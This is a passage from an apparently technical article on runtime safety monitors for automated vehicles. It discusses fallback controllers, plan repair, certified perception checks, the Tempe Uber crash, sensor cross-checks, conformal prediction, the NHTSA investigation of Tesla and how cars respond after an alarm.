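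The fallback's guarantee depends on when the monitor detects the problem. If the monitor detects a bad command before it reaches the brakes or steering, the fallback can replace it and the proof still holds. The monitor can detect a physical deviation only in the next reading, after it has happened. The theorem for this case applies to a fallback that acts from the start of the violation, so a real car needs enough margin to stay safe during one step of delay.

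Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for aircraft, a water tank, trains, road traffic and a ground robot, but simulated only the first three. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, even when the actuators were inexact, but they misclassified some steps when there was sensor error. The results support the method but do not measure its performance on a road.

The guarantee also requires that sensor error never exceed Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, to remove faulty readings beforehand. The guarantee therefore does not cover a pedestrian the perception system fails to detect.

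### REDriver: repairing the plan

Braking is a crude correction for many mistakes, such as a plan to stop slightly beyond a stop line. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that changes the plan instead. The monitor sits between the planner and the controller of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and checks each plan against a formal version of Chinese traffic law.

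REDriver checks the plan's margin against a threshold because predictions about other traffic may be wrong. If the margin is below the threshold, REDriver finds the earliest moment when this happens. It then calculates which quantity would raise the margin most, usually the speed or position at that moment, and changes it.

In one example, a light is about to turn red. Six seconds into the plan, the car would be 8.15 metres from the stop line. The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so the margin is 6.15, which is below the example's threshold of 10. REDriver therefore moves that point of the plan back by 7.7 metres and sends the revised plan to the controller.

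Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* for repairing only the part of a plan that breaks a rule, because making a completely new plan takes more computing and a car that keeps changing its plan can confuse other road users.

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulated junction scenarios that another program had generated to make Apollo break the law. They ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the number of runs in which the car obeyed the traffic-light rules and the share of plans that REDriver changed.

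| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.6 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 98 (6% changed) | 80 (17% changed) |
| Single-direction | 18 | 91 (3% changed) | 35 (43% changed) |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 (8% changed) | 43 (52% changed) |

The lower threshold prevented most violations at the first two junctions, but the gain at the T-junction is small enough to be chance. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo's own emergency stop command correctly overrides any repaired plan.

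The last column shows the effect of false alarms. Many legal plans have a margin of exactly 1, so at a threshold of 1.0 REDriver changed plans that needed no repair. At the single-direction junction, it changed 14 times as many plans and lost most of the benefit, so the more cautious setting made the car less law-abiding. Sun and colleagues picked the range of thresholds from trial runs of the same scenarios, so a developer could not assume that 0.6 would work elsewhere.

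The checks caused little delay, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. A car at 50 km/h travels 17 centimetres in 12 milliseconds.

These results concern compliance with traffic law and do not show that REDriver prevents crashes. At the first two junctions, Apollo's typical offence was to wait at a green light when it had room to go, and REDriver made it drive on. That is an improvement, but it becomes dangerous if perception has missed a pedestrian on the crossing, and REDriver relies on its sensor data being accurate. Several rules were not tested because the simulator did not support features such as fog lights.

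### Checking a planner that explains itself

Some new driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, so a monitor can check the reasoning as well as the path. If the reasoning is that the car should yield but the path goes straight on, at least one of them is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether such contradictions reveal unsafe paths.

In 100 cases with reliable reasoning, 9 paths were unsafe. Monitors that described the path relative to the car flagged 5 or 6 of these and gave false alarms on 28 to 44 of the 91 safe paths. Monitors that also considered the lanes flagged more of the unsafe paths and gave 18 to 38 false alarms. Conventional monitors that did not use the text, such as one based on the time gap to the vehicle ahead, flagged at most 4 of the unsafe paths. The fastest version could make about ten checks a second.

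So the text contains useful information, although nine unsafe cases are very few. The monitor raises too many false alarms to be used to apply the brakes. Even the best version flagged a fifth of the safe paths, which at ten checks a second could mean two false alarms every second. False alarms would matter less if engineers used the monitor to select recordings for review. The method also offers little protection when the reasoning and the path are consistent but neither accounts for a cyclist.

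### Certified Control and the problem of perception

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists six criteria for a safe path. A monitor can calculate whether a path meets most of them, such as respecting the tyres' grip and the traffic rules. But the first criterion is that the system has perceived every object properly, and a monitor cannot check that if it receives its list of objects from the planner's own perception software.

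Jackson and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of Simplex in a car. The arrangement assumes that the controller is the part most likely to fail, whereas in a car perception is more complicated and more error-prone. A monitor could have its own simplified perception, but they argue that it would then lack one of three properties:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
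- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the planned action is dangerous.
- It should be sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions.

In falling snow, a lidar monitor that brakes for a few nearby points will stop the car for snowflakes. If it brakes only when a tenth of all points are near, it will miss a motorcycle that covers less than that. A good filter can tell snow from a motorcycle, but it is complicated software that engineers would also have to verify. By this account, automatic emergency braking is not sensitive enough, because it may act too late to avoid the crash. A monitor for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

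The solution relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The complex main system has to produce a certificate that the way ahead is clear. The certificate contains the proposed action and a selection of lidar points, each digitally signed by the sensor so that the main system cannot forge any. Every point is evidence that the laser beam travelled to it without hitting anything nearer.

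The monitor checks that no point is closer than the stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the spaces between them are small. If all three hold, no obstacle within the stopping distance can be both taller and wider than those spaces. The main system may use any filter to leave out the snowflakes. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch as well, the points have a hole where the branch is, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

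Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a lidar. They dropped bits of paper in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the way was clear. They then altered the filter so that it removed plastic cables standing in for branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. They proved the monitor correct by hand.

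That ratio of almost 70 to 1 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries. The code written for the task is only three times as long as the monitor. Still, a conventional monitor with the same filter would also depend on those libraries, and a real car's perception software is far larger. The snow test was a demonstration and did not measure how often the monitor would stop a car needlessly.

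The claim that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties is based on examples, not a proof. It is convincing for snow and for cameras, which need neural networks. It is weaker for a car whose operational design domain excludes snow, because a simple lidar check may then be tolerant enough. Other researchers still pursue conventional designs. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) aims for verifiable collision avoidance even when obstacle detection fails.

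Certified Control does not guarantee all three properties either. Engineers can prove that the monitor rejects inadequate evidence, but whether the car keeps driving in harmless snow depends on the unverified software that has to find good evidence. In a white-out, or when that software has a bug, it cannot produce a valid certificate, and the car stops on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues accept this, but admit that it is a problem when stopping is itself risky. False alarms still happen, but they come from the unverified software instead of the monitor. This trade is worthwhile because a fault in the complicated software now tends to stop the car instead of letting it hit something.

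It has a similar advantage with dark objects. If a black car returns no points, an ordinary perception system may treat the area as empty road, whereas a certificate has a gap where the points are missing.

The size of the permitted holes affects which obstacles the monitor can miss. At 26 metres, the stopping distance in the earlier street example, lidar beams 2 degrees apart vertically leave gaps of about 90 centimetres, large enough for a crawling child to fit between them. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps shrink to 9 centimetres. Even then, the monitor could miss a thin pole, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

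The certificate also describes only the lane's current state, so it does not cover a cyclist who is about to enter from the side. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding conditions from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for crossing traffic. The main system must also be able to supply the evidence for its decision. Even if it drives well, a single neural network that does the whole task may be unable to do this.

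## Monitors that check perception and driving conditions

A monitor that checks driving decisions can work correctly and still approve a path that kills a pedestrian if the perception system misses her or detects her as standing still when she is walking. Developers therefore also monitor perception and driving conditions. A 2018 crash showed why checking for broken sensors isn't enough.

### The crash in Tempe

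On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

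| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
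| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. The software then changed its label for her at least seven times, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not determine which way she was moving, so it usually treated her as standing still. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along her traffic lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

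The car had room to stop for much of this time. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from Herzberg and needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, but at 1.5 seconds before impact it had only 28 metres left.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB it had added this delay because it feared false alarms. Without the delay, but with the same limits on braking, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. Most of the chance to save her had passed earlier, while the software kept reclassifying her.

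The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the test operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because the radar had detected the pedestrian by then.

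*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) distinguishes two weaknesses of machine learning that both resemble what happened in this crash. A model lacks robustness if it gives inconsistent outputs for similar inputs, as the changing labels suggest, and lacks generalisation if it responds unpredictably to new inputs. A monitor can detect an unstable label much more easily than poor generalisation, because it can compare each result with the one before.

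### Sensor self-tests

The simplest monitors check a sensor's own condition. They read its voltage, temperature and time stamps, the sequence number of each image, and the share of black or overexposed pixels. They compare each value with a fixed limit and report the sensor as working, degraded or failed. These checks can catch a frozen camera that keeps sending the same image, or a lidar whose motor has slowed.

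A monitor that counts overexposed pixels across the whole image can miss a small but important loss of data. Suppose a camera with 3,840 by 2,160 pixels covers 60 degrees horizontally, and low sun overexposes a disc 3 degrees across. The disc takes up about 0.35 percent of the image, so a monitor that allows 1 percent of pixels to be overexposed raises no alarm. But a traffic lamp 100 metres away is about 11 pixels wide, so the disc can hide it completely. A better test would use the map to work out where the lamp should appear and check that part of the image.

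Self-tests also can't detect when the software misinterprets good data. In the Tempe crash, the radar and lidar supplied usable measurements, but the software misinterpreted them.

### Comparing sensors with one another

A cross-check takes the objects reported by two sensors, matches those that are close together, and tests whether their positions agree within the expected error. If sensor A measures distance a with a typical error σ₁, and sensor B measures b with a typical error σ₂, the monitor can calculate

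z = |a − b| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose a lidar puts a pedestrian at 28.1 metres with a typical error of 0.1 metres, while software uses a camera image to estimate 33 metres with a typical error of 2 metres. Then z is about 2.4, which is below a limit of 3, so the monitor accepts the difference as ordinary error. If the camera estimate were 40 metres, z would be about 6, and the monitor would report a conflict. The monitor also reports any object that only one sensor detects when both should.

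When two sensors disagree, the monitor often can't determine which is wrong. A third sensor can settle the disagreement, but the majority may be mistaken. In dense fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a pedestrian whom the radar detects, and a simple majority vote would discard the radar's detection. It is usually safer to treat a lone detection as a reason to drive cautiously than to ignore it.

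Cross-checks also depend on sensors failing for different reasons. Suppose each of two sensors misses one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same object is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 10 percent of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy snow. The probability of a joint miss becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

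That is about one in 10,000, or a hundred times worse. Almost all of these joint misses come from the shared cause, so making the independent misses rarer would hardly help, and neither would adding a third sensor that fails in the same snow. If engineers halved the shared part to 5 percent, perhaps by heating both sensor windows, joint misses would fall by almost half.

Besides bad weather, a shared power supply or clock can make two sensors fail together, and training both perception models on the same mislabelled images can give them the same errors. In Tempe the sensors were different, but their data went into one system for labelling objects and predicting their paths, and that system lost track of where Herzberg was going. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have served as a separate check, but Uber had switched them off. NTSB found that this removed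 a layer of safety redundancy.

### Consistency over time

Real objects move continuously and do not change type, so a monitor can detect perception errors by tracking each object over time. It stores the object's recent positions, speeds and labels, predicts where the object should be next, and compares the prediction with the new measurement. It flags sudden jumps, objects that appear or disappear in full view, and labels that keep changing.

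Engineers often accept a measurement if it is within three standard deviations of the prediction. Patel and colleagues describe a study that uses such a three-sigma rule, together with an estimate of visibility, to adjust how a vehicle calculates its position in fog. Even in clear weather, the rule rejects some good readings. If errors follow a bell curve, about 0.27 percent of good readings fall outside the limit, or about 97 an hour at ten readings a second.

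In Tempe, a monitor that counted label changes might have raised an alarm by about 3 seconds before impact, depending on how many changes it allowed. A monitor that ignored the labels and connected Herzberg's successive positions could have done better, because those positions would have shown her crossing the road.

This method misses mistakes that perception makes consistently, such as labelling a white lorry as sky in every image. It can also raise false alarms when a pedestrian disappears behind a van, so the monitor must account for areas the sensors can't cover. Software that smooths perception results before the monitor receives them can hide the instability that the monitor is meant to detect.

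### Disagreement between several models

A neural network that labels an object usually gives a confidence score, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian". Ideally, nine out of ten such labels would be correct, but networks are often too confident, especially about images unlike those in their training data. As a further check, engineers train an ensemble of several networks for the same task, each starting from different random values, and run them all on the same image. The monitor calculates the average score and how widely the scores vary.

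| | Scores for "pedestrian" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred figure | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Person carrying a large mirror | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Kangaroo, for models trained without any | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In these invented examples, the average alone does not separate the first two cases. The networks all give similarly uncertain predictions for the blurred image, so more training would probably not help much. Their predictions differ for the person with the mirror, which suggests that they have learned too little about such people. Adee draws roughly this distinction between chance and lack of knowledge.

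The last row is the dangerous case, because all five networks output "no pedestrian" and none can recognize a kangaroo. Networks trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps, which is another shared cause of failure. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing as one network, unless the networks share some layers, which makes them less independent. If no network proposes an object at all, there may be no score to compare.

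### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another monitor tests whether the image itself is unlike anything in the training data. Before a network names an object, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Engineers record the average m and standard deviation s of each feature over the training images. For a new image with features x, a simple measure of how unusual it is would be

D = √[((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)² + …]

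If one feature is 3 standard deviations from its average and another is 4, D is 5. If these are the only two features, and they are independent and follow bell curves, 99 percent of ordinary images have a D below about 3, so the monitor would flag this one. Real networks have hundreds of features that depend on one another, so practical versions of the formula have to allow for this.

The resulting score measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is. A new billboard may be very unusual but harmless, while a pedestrian in a dark coat may look ordinary to the network and still go undetected. A monitor of this kind might also have missed the danger in the Tempe crash, because a woman with a bicycle is a common sight. Uber's design had not accounted for pedestrians crossing where she did, and to flag that, the monitor would have had to examine movement as well as single images.

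Setting the threshold is difficult because engineers have plenty of ordinary images but can't collect examples of everything unfamiliar. They can choose what share of ordinary images the monitor will flag, but they can measure its detection rate only on the strange objects they thought to test. That rate may not hold for objects they left out.

### Conformal prediction

The safe-distance formulas need a limit on measurement error. Conformal prediction can calculate one from test data without assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

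Engineers first collect n calibration examples that they did not use for training, such as pedestrians whose true distance they have surveyed. For each example they calculate the size of the error, |y − ŷ|, where y is the true distance and ŷ is the system's estimate. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate α. The limit q is the error at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

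where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new pedestrian, the system reports the range from ŷ − q to ŷ + q, and

P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and a failure rate of 1 percent, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres and the system estimates a distance of 28 metres, the range is 27.2 to 28.8 metres. The planner can use 27.2 metres. If the method scales the range to the difficulty of each image, a monitor can also raise an alarm when the range becomes too wide to be useful.

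The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that reordering the examples would not change their joint probability. Roughly, the car must meet the same mix of conditions in which the engineers collected the data. If they recorded pedestrians only in clear weather and the car then drives into fog, the errors may be much larger, and the 99 percent guarantee no longer applies.

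Averages can hide this. Suppose the range contains the true distance 99 percent of the time in clear weather and 80 percent of the time in fog. If 2 percent of measurements are in fog, the overall figure is still 98.6 percent. Even if conditions don't change, the guarantee holds only on average across pedestrians, so the 1 percent of failures could all involve children.

Engineers can partly correct for changing conditions by adjusting the failure rate during the drive:

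αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the system adapts. After a miss, the next range is wider. This requires the car to learn the true distance soon afterwards, perhaps from a more accurate measurement at close range. The correction also works only in the long run, so the range can still be too narrow for the first pedestrian the car meets in fog.

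Calculating a limit for a very small failure rate takes a lot of data, with at least 999,999 calibration examples needed for a rate of one in a million. Like any error margin, the range does not help if perception has missed a pedestrian.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares current conditions with the limits the manufacturer has declared. It can use the car's position and speed, the time of day, a map, weather reports, and estimates of visibility and road grip. It reports whether the car is inside the ODD, close to its edge, or outside it, and ideally also estimates how soon the car will leave it.

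Some driving conditions are far easier to check than others. Uber's software could be switched on only along routes the company had mapped. According to the NTSB, Uber also excluded heavy rain and snow but relied on its operators to respect those limits, and a driverless taxi has no operator to do this.

The monitor therefore has to measure visibility, preferably by what the sensors can still detect. For example, it can check whether the lidar detects posts and walls whose positions are on the map. If the lidar normally detects posts 100 metres away but now detects none beyond 25 metres, the monitor can treat 25 metres as the lidar's range. To stop within that distance, with a half-second response and braking of 6 m/s², the car should drive no faster than about 14.6 m/s (53 km/h).

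Such a test can still overestimate how well the lidar detects objects. Road signs reflect laser light strongly, so the lidar may detect a sign at 25 metres and miss a person in a dark coat at 20. On an empty stretch of road, there may be no mapped posts to test against. The monitor also measures conditions only around the car, and the fog may be much thicker beyond the next bend.

Regulators have begun to look at this kind of monitoring. In March 2026, China gave the UN's artificial intelligence group five papers on automated driving. Judging by the titles listed by GlobalAutoRegs, one is about the uncertainty of object detectors and another is about measuring the risk from functional insufficiencies during a drive.

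### What a 1 percent false alarm rate means

A monitor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If even 1 percent of those checks wrongly raise an alarm, there are 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. If the car braked each time, passengers would probably not accept it, and the cars behind would be at risk.

To keep false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the monitor could be wrong only once in 36 million checks. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day, would still have 30 false alarms a day.

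Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in a million checks, or once every 28 hours. In practice the reduction is smaller, because a puddle that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another a tenth of a second later. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response by two tenths of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Uber's one-second delay served a similar purpose, and the car covered about 19 metres in that second.

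A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every fault. The test data matter just as much. If a monitor detects 95 percent of faults in a test set where half the images are faulty, its false alarms may still far outnumber its correct ones on ordinary roads, where faults are much rarer. If a perception failure happens once in 100 hours, a monitor that checks 10 images per second with a 1 percent false alarm rate will raise about 36,000 false alarms for each failure.

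Developers can also use a sensitive threshold for mild responses, such as slowing down slightly, and a much stricter one for hard braking.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone, began removing radar from its cars in 2021. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), from the Chinese car column 试驾备忘录, summarises the company's reasons. Elon Musk argues that conflicting data from different sensors confuse the system, and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla also developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it, saying it added more noise than useful information. Most large Chinese carmakers use several kinds of sensor, including lidar, which now costs around 1,000 yuan and is fitted to some cars priced at about 100,000 yuan. The article is labelled as AI-generated from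 public information, so it is more useful as a guide to the arguments than as independent evidence.

Tesla's argument has some merit. A false radar detection can make a car brake unnecessarily, and software that combines sensors badly can be worse than software that uses one sensor well. The Tempe car had radar, lidar and cameras, and it still hit and killed Herzberg.

A monitor can use conflicts between sensors to detect errors. If the radar detects a stopped car and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong. A camera-only system can compare its cameras with one another, but the same glare or dust can affect all those facing the same way. The system then has to judge how degraded the images are from the images themselves, which is possible when the whole image is grey but much harder when glare covers one small part.

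The US investigation into Tesla's crashes in poor visibility concerns a monitor of this kind. When Tesla began relying on cameras alone, it added software meant to detect when poor visibility was impairing them and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

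On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for the kind of data that any evaluation of a perception monitor needs. For each condition, such as fog or glare, Tesla must give the time from when it first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from recognition until the system alerts the driver. A car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres during each second of these delays. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

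In the letter, the agency also demands all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting, says that Musk once conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. It adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the degraded-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

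Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 still treated the investigation as open.

The investigation so far supports only the conclusion that Tesla's monitor failed in at least some common conditions. The agency started from crashes and has not counted the drives on which the software gave a timely warning, so its findings do not give the monitor's detection rate. They also do not prove that radar would have prevented the crashes. Engineers could test this by replaying drives in glare and dust from cars that carry both cameras and radar, and comparing how often the system misses a vehicle with and without the radar data. For a car with no driver to warn, the case for a second kind of sensor seems strong,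 because the monitor needs some evidence that does not come from the camera it is checking.

### When one model does everything

Most perception monitors check a list of objects, but an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands, may never produce one.

| Check | With separate perception and planning | With one end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-tests | Sensor condition | The same |
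| Comparison between sensors | Positions and types of objects | Raw data only, unless the monitor has its own perception |
| Consistency over time | Position, speed and label of each object | Changes in the planned path |
| Ensemble | Disagreement about objects | Disagreement about paths |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Features of images and objects | Features of images |
| Conformal prediction | Error in each object's position | Difference from a path that a human drove |
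| ODD monitoring | Conditions and visibility | The same, if the visibility test does not need the model's objects |

Engineers can measure the true distance to a pedestrian, but a traffic situation may have many correct paths. Disagreement between models is therefore a weak sign of a planning error, because one model may pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, both safely. Similarity to a human driver's path is also a weak sign of safety, since a path can be very close to the human's and still clip a cyclist, or be very different and safe.

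The Tempe investigation would also have been harder with an end-to-end model. The system recorded its labels and predictions several times a second, and investigators used these records to learn that the software had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Without those records, they might have had only images, sensor readings and the fact that the car did not brake.

Developers can train the model to report objects as well as a path, which gives the monitor something to check. But the path may not depend on the reported objects. The model could correctly report a pedestrian and still plan a path through her, or report an empty road while braking for something it detected in the image. Giving the monitor a separate perception system avoids this problem, but requires more computing and adds another source of false alarms. That system could be limited to a simple task, such as using lidar to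 check that the lane ahead is empty for the stopping distance.

In October 2026 Japan submitted a proposal on end-to-end systems to the UN group that is developing the ADS rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal lists flexible responses to traffic and lower costs as advantages of these systems, because they depend less on detailed maps, and their black-box nature as a drawback. Japan proposed that the group identify and discuss the main issues, consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules where necessary. The proposal does not yet require any particular monitor or intermediate result.

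The Netherlands presented a different approach to the UN's artificial intelligence group the same month. Manufacturers would run a management system for AI that covers data, development, testing, changes and monitoring in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this approach would avoid AI tests for specific products and new approval for each model update. Good procedures make it more likely that somebody has tested the model on pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing. But they would not give a monitor in the car anything more to check, so a rule about intermediate results or independent perception would still have to come from the process Japan has proposed.

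## What the vehicle does after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the automated driving system (ADS) must choose a response that its remaining equipment can carry out. Some responses keep the car moving, while the strongest stops it wherever it is. Two incidents in San Francisco showed that stopping is not always safe.

### From slowing down to stopping in the lane

Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, published a scale that sorts malfunctions into five degraded states, as part of a crash investigation it had commissioned. In the first, the car finishes its shift, then goes for service. In the second, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot. In the third, it pulls over. In the fourth, the main driving system has partly failed, so a secondary system slows the car gradually and avoids places such as junctions. In the fifth, the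 main system has failed completely, and the car stops quickly in its lane.

The car may have to make similar choices in fog or at a confusing junction, even though nothing is broken. It may also be able to ask a person for help. The times below are rough examples for a car in a city.

| Response | What must still work | Time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Brakes, and an estimate of how far the sensors still reach | 2 seconds from 50 to 30 km/h | Other drivers follow too closely or overtake |
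| Restrict manoeuvres, such as lane changes | Normal driving on the routes that remain | Minutes | The car carries on with a known weakness |
| Ask a remote helper | Radio link, cameras and a free helper | Seconds to many minutes | The car waits in the way, or the helper misjudges the scene |
| Hand over to a person in the car | An alert person, and an ADS that can drive in the meantime | Several seconds or more | The person takes over too late or without understanding the danger |
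| Pull over | Steering, brakes, and sensors that cover the sides and rear | 10 to 30 seconds | The car crosses the path of a cyclist it cannot detect |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | 3 to 4 seconds | Another vehicle hits the car, or an ambulance cannot get past |

Slowing down is often a good first response because it helps even when the cause of the alarm is unclear. A car at 30 km/h has only 36 percent of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h. If the alarm is false, slowing down delays the passenger by only a few seconds.

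Pulling over disturbs traffic less than stopping in the lane, but more of the car's equipment has to be working. If the nearest gap at the kerb is 150 metres ahead and the car drives there at 8 m/s, it has to keep detecting cyclists for about 19 seconds with sensors that may have caused the alarm.

Stopping in the lane takes much less time. One amendment to the draft UN rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, pairs fallback with a deceleration of 4 m/s², at which a car stops from 50 km/h in 3.5 seconds. Much of the remaining danger comes from the traffic behind. The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver travelling at 30 m/s covers 60 to 90 metres in that time and another 90 while braking at 5 m/s². That is 150 to 180 metres in total, so a driver who comes round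 a bend and first sees the stopped car 120 metres ahead will hit it.

### Handing over to a person in the car

Only a Level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. The response times Exponent cites are for people who are already driving, and a person watching a film also has to look up and work out what is happening. A handover therefore suits an alarm such as "the motorway ends in 2 kilometres", but not one for a sudden brake failure.

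In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC proposed detailed rules for this transition, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The ADS would pause the film when the handover began and give stronger warnings if the person did not respond. It would give up control gradually and could take it back if the car became unsafe. If the person was not ready in time, or there was too little time for a handover at all, the car would go to a mitigated risk condition (MRC).

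The proposals would also replace contact with the steering wheel as the test of readiness. The person would instead have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transition. This is a better test because somebody can rest a hand on the wheel while half asleep.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

A British paper from October 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

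- In remote fleet management, staff observe the vehicles without driving them.
- In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information, and the ADS keeps driving.
- In remote driving, the person does the driving.
- Remote termination disables an automated feature until somebody lifts the order.

A slow connection is much more dangerous for remote driving than for remote assistance. If the video and the driver's command take a total of 0.3 seconds to arrive, a car at 50 km/h covers an extra 4 metres before it starts to brake. If the connection fails, nobody is driving, so the car still needs its own fallback. With remote assistance, the ADS continues to avoid collisions, and a car waiting somewhere safe can tolerate a delay of several seconds.

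Waymo's remote "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The car may not move even after it gets an answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that an automated driving system (ADS) will reject everything a remote helper recommends. Rejecting the advice protects people when the helper has overlooked somebody, but it leaves the car stuck when the ADS is wrong.

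### Fallback equipment that does not share the fault

A backup braking system that fails only once in 1,000 tests can fail far more often in real emergencies, because the fault that makes the car use the backup may also disable it. This could happen if both braking systems draw on the same battery, for example. If one in 20 of these faults disables the backup, it will fail in about one in 20 emergencies.

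A car therefore needs a second power supply, a second way to brake, and enough working sensors to complete its fallback manoeuvre after one fails. A second computer helps if the first overheats, but if both run the same software, one bug can stop both. If the car suddenly loses perception, it can follow a fail-safe path that its monitor stored earlier, since this mainly requires it to measure its own motion. But after a few seconds, other traffic may have moved into that path.

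Duplicate equipment does not help much when fog or something else outside the car causes the problem, so the car has to begin its fallback while its sensors still reach far enough for it to finish. Remote assistance is also vulnerable to outside causes, because a disaster that leaves the car needing help may also bring down the mobile network.

### How safe an MRC has to be

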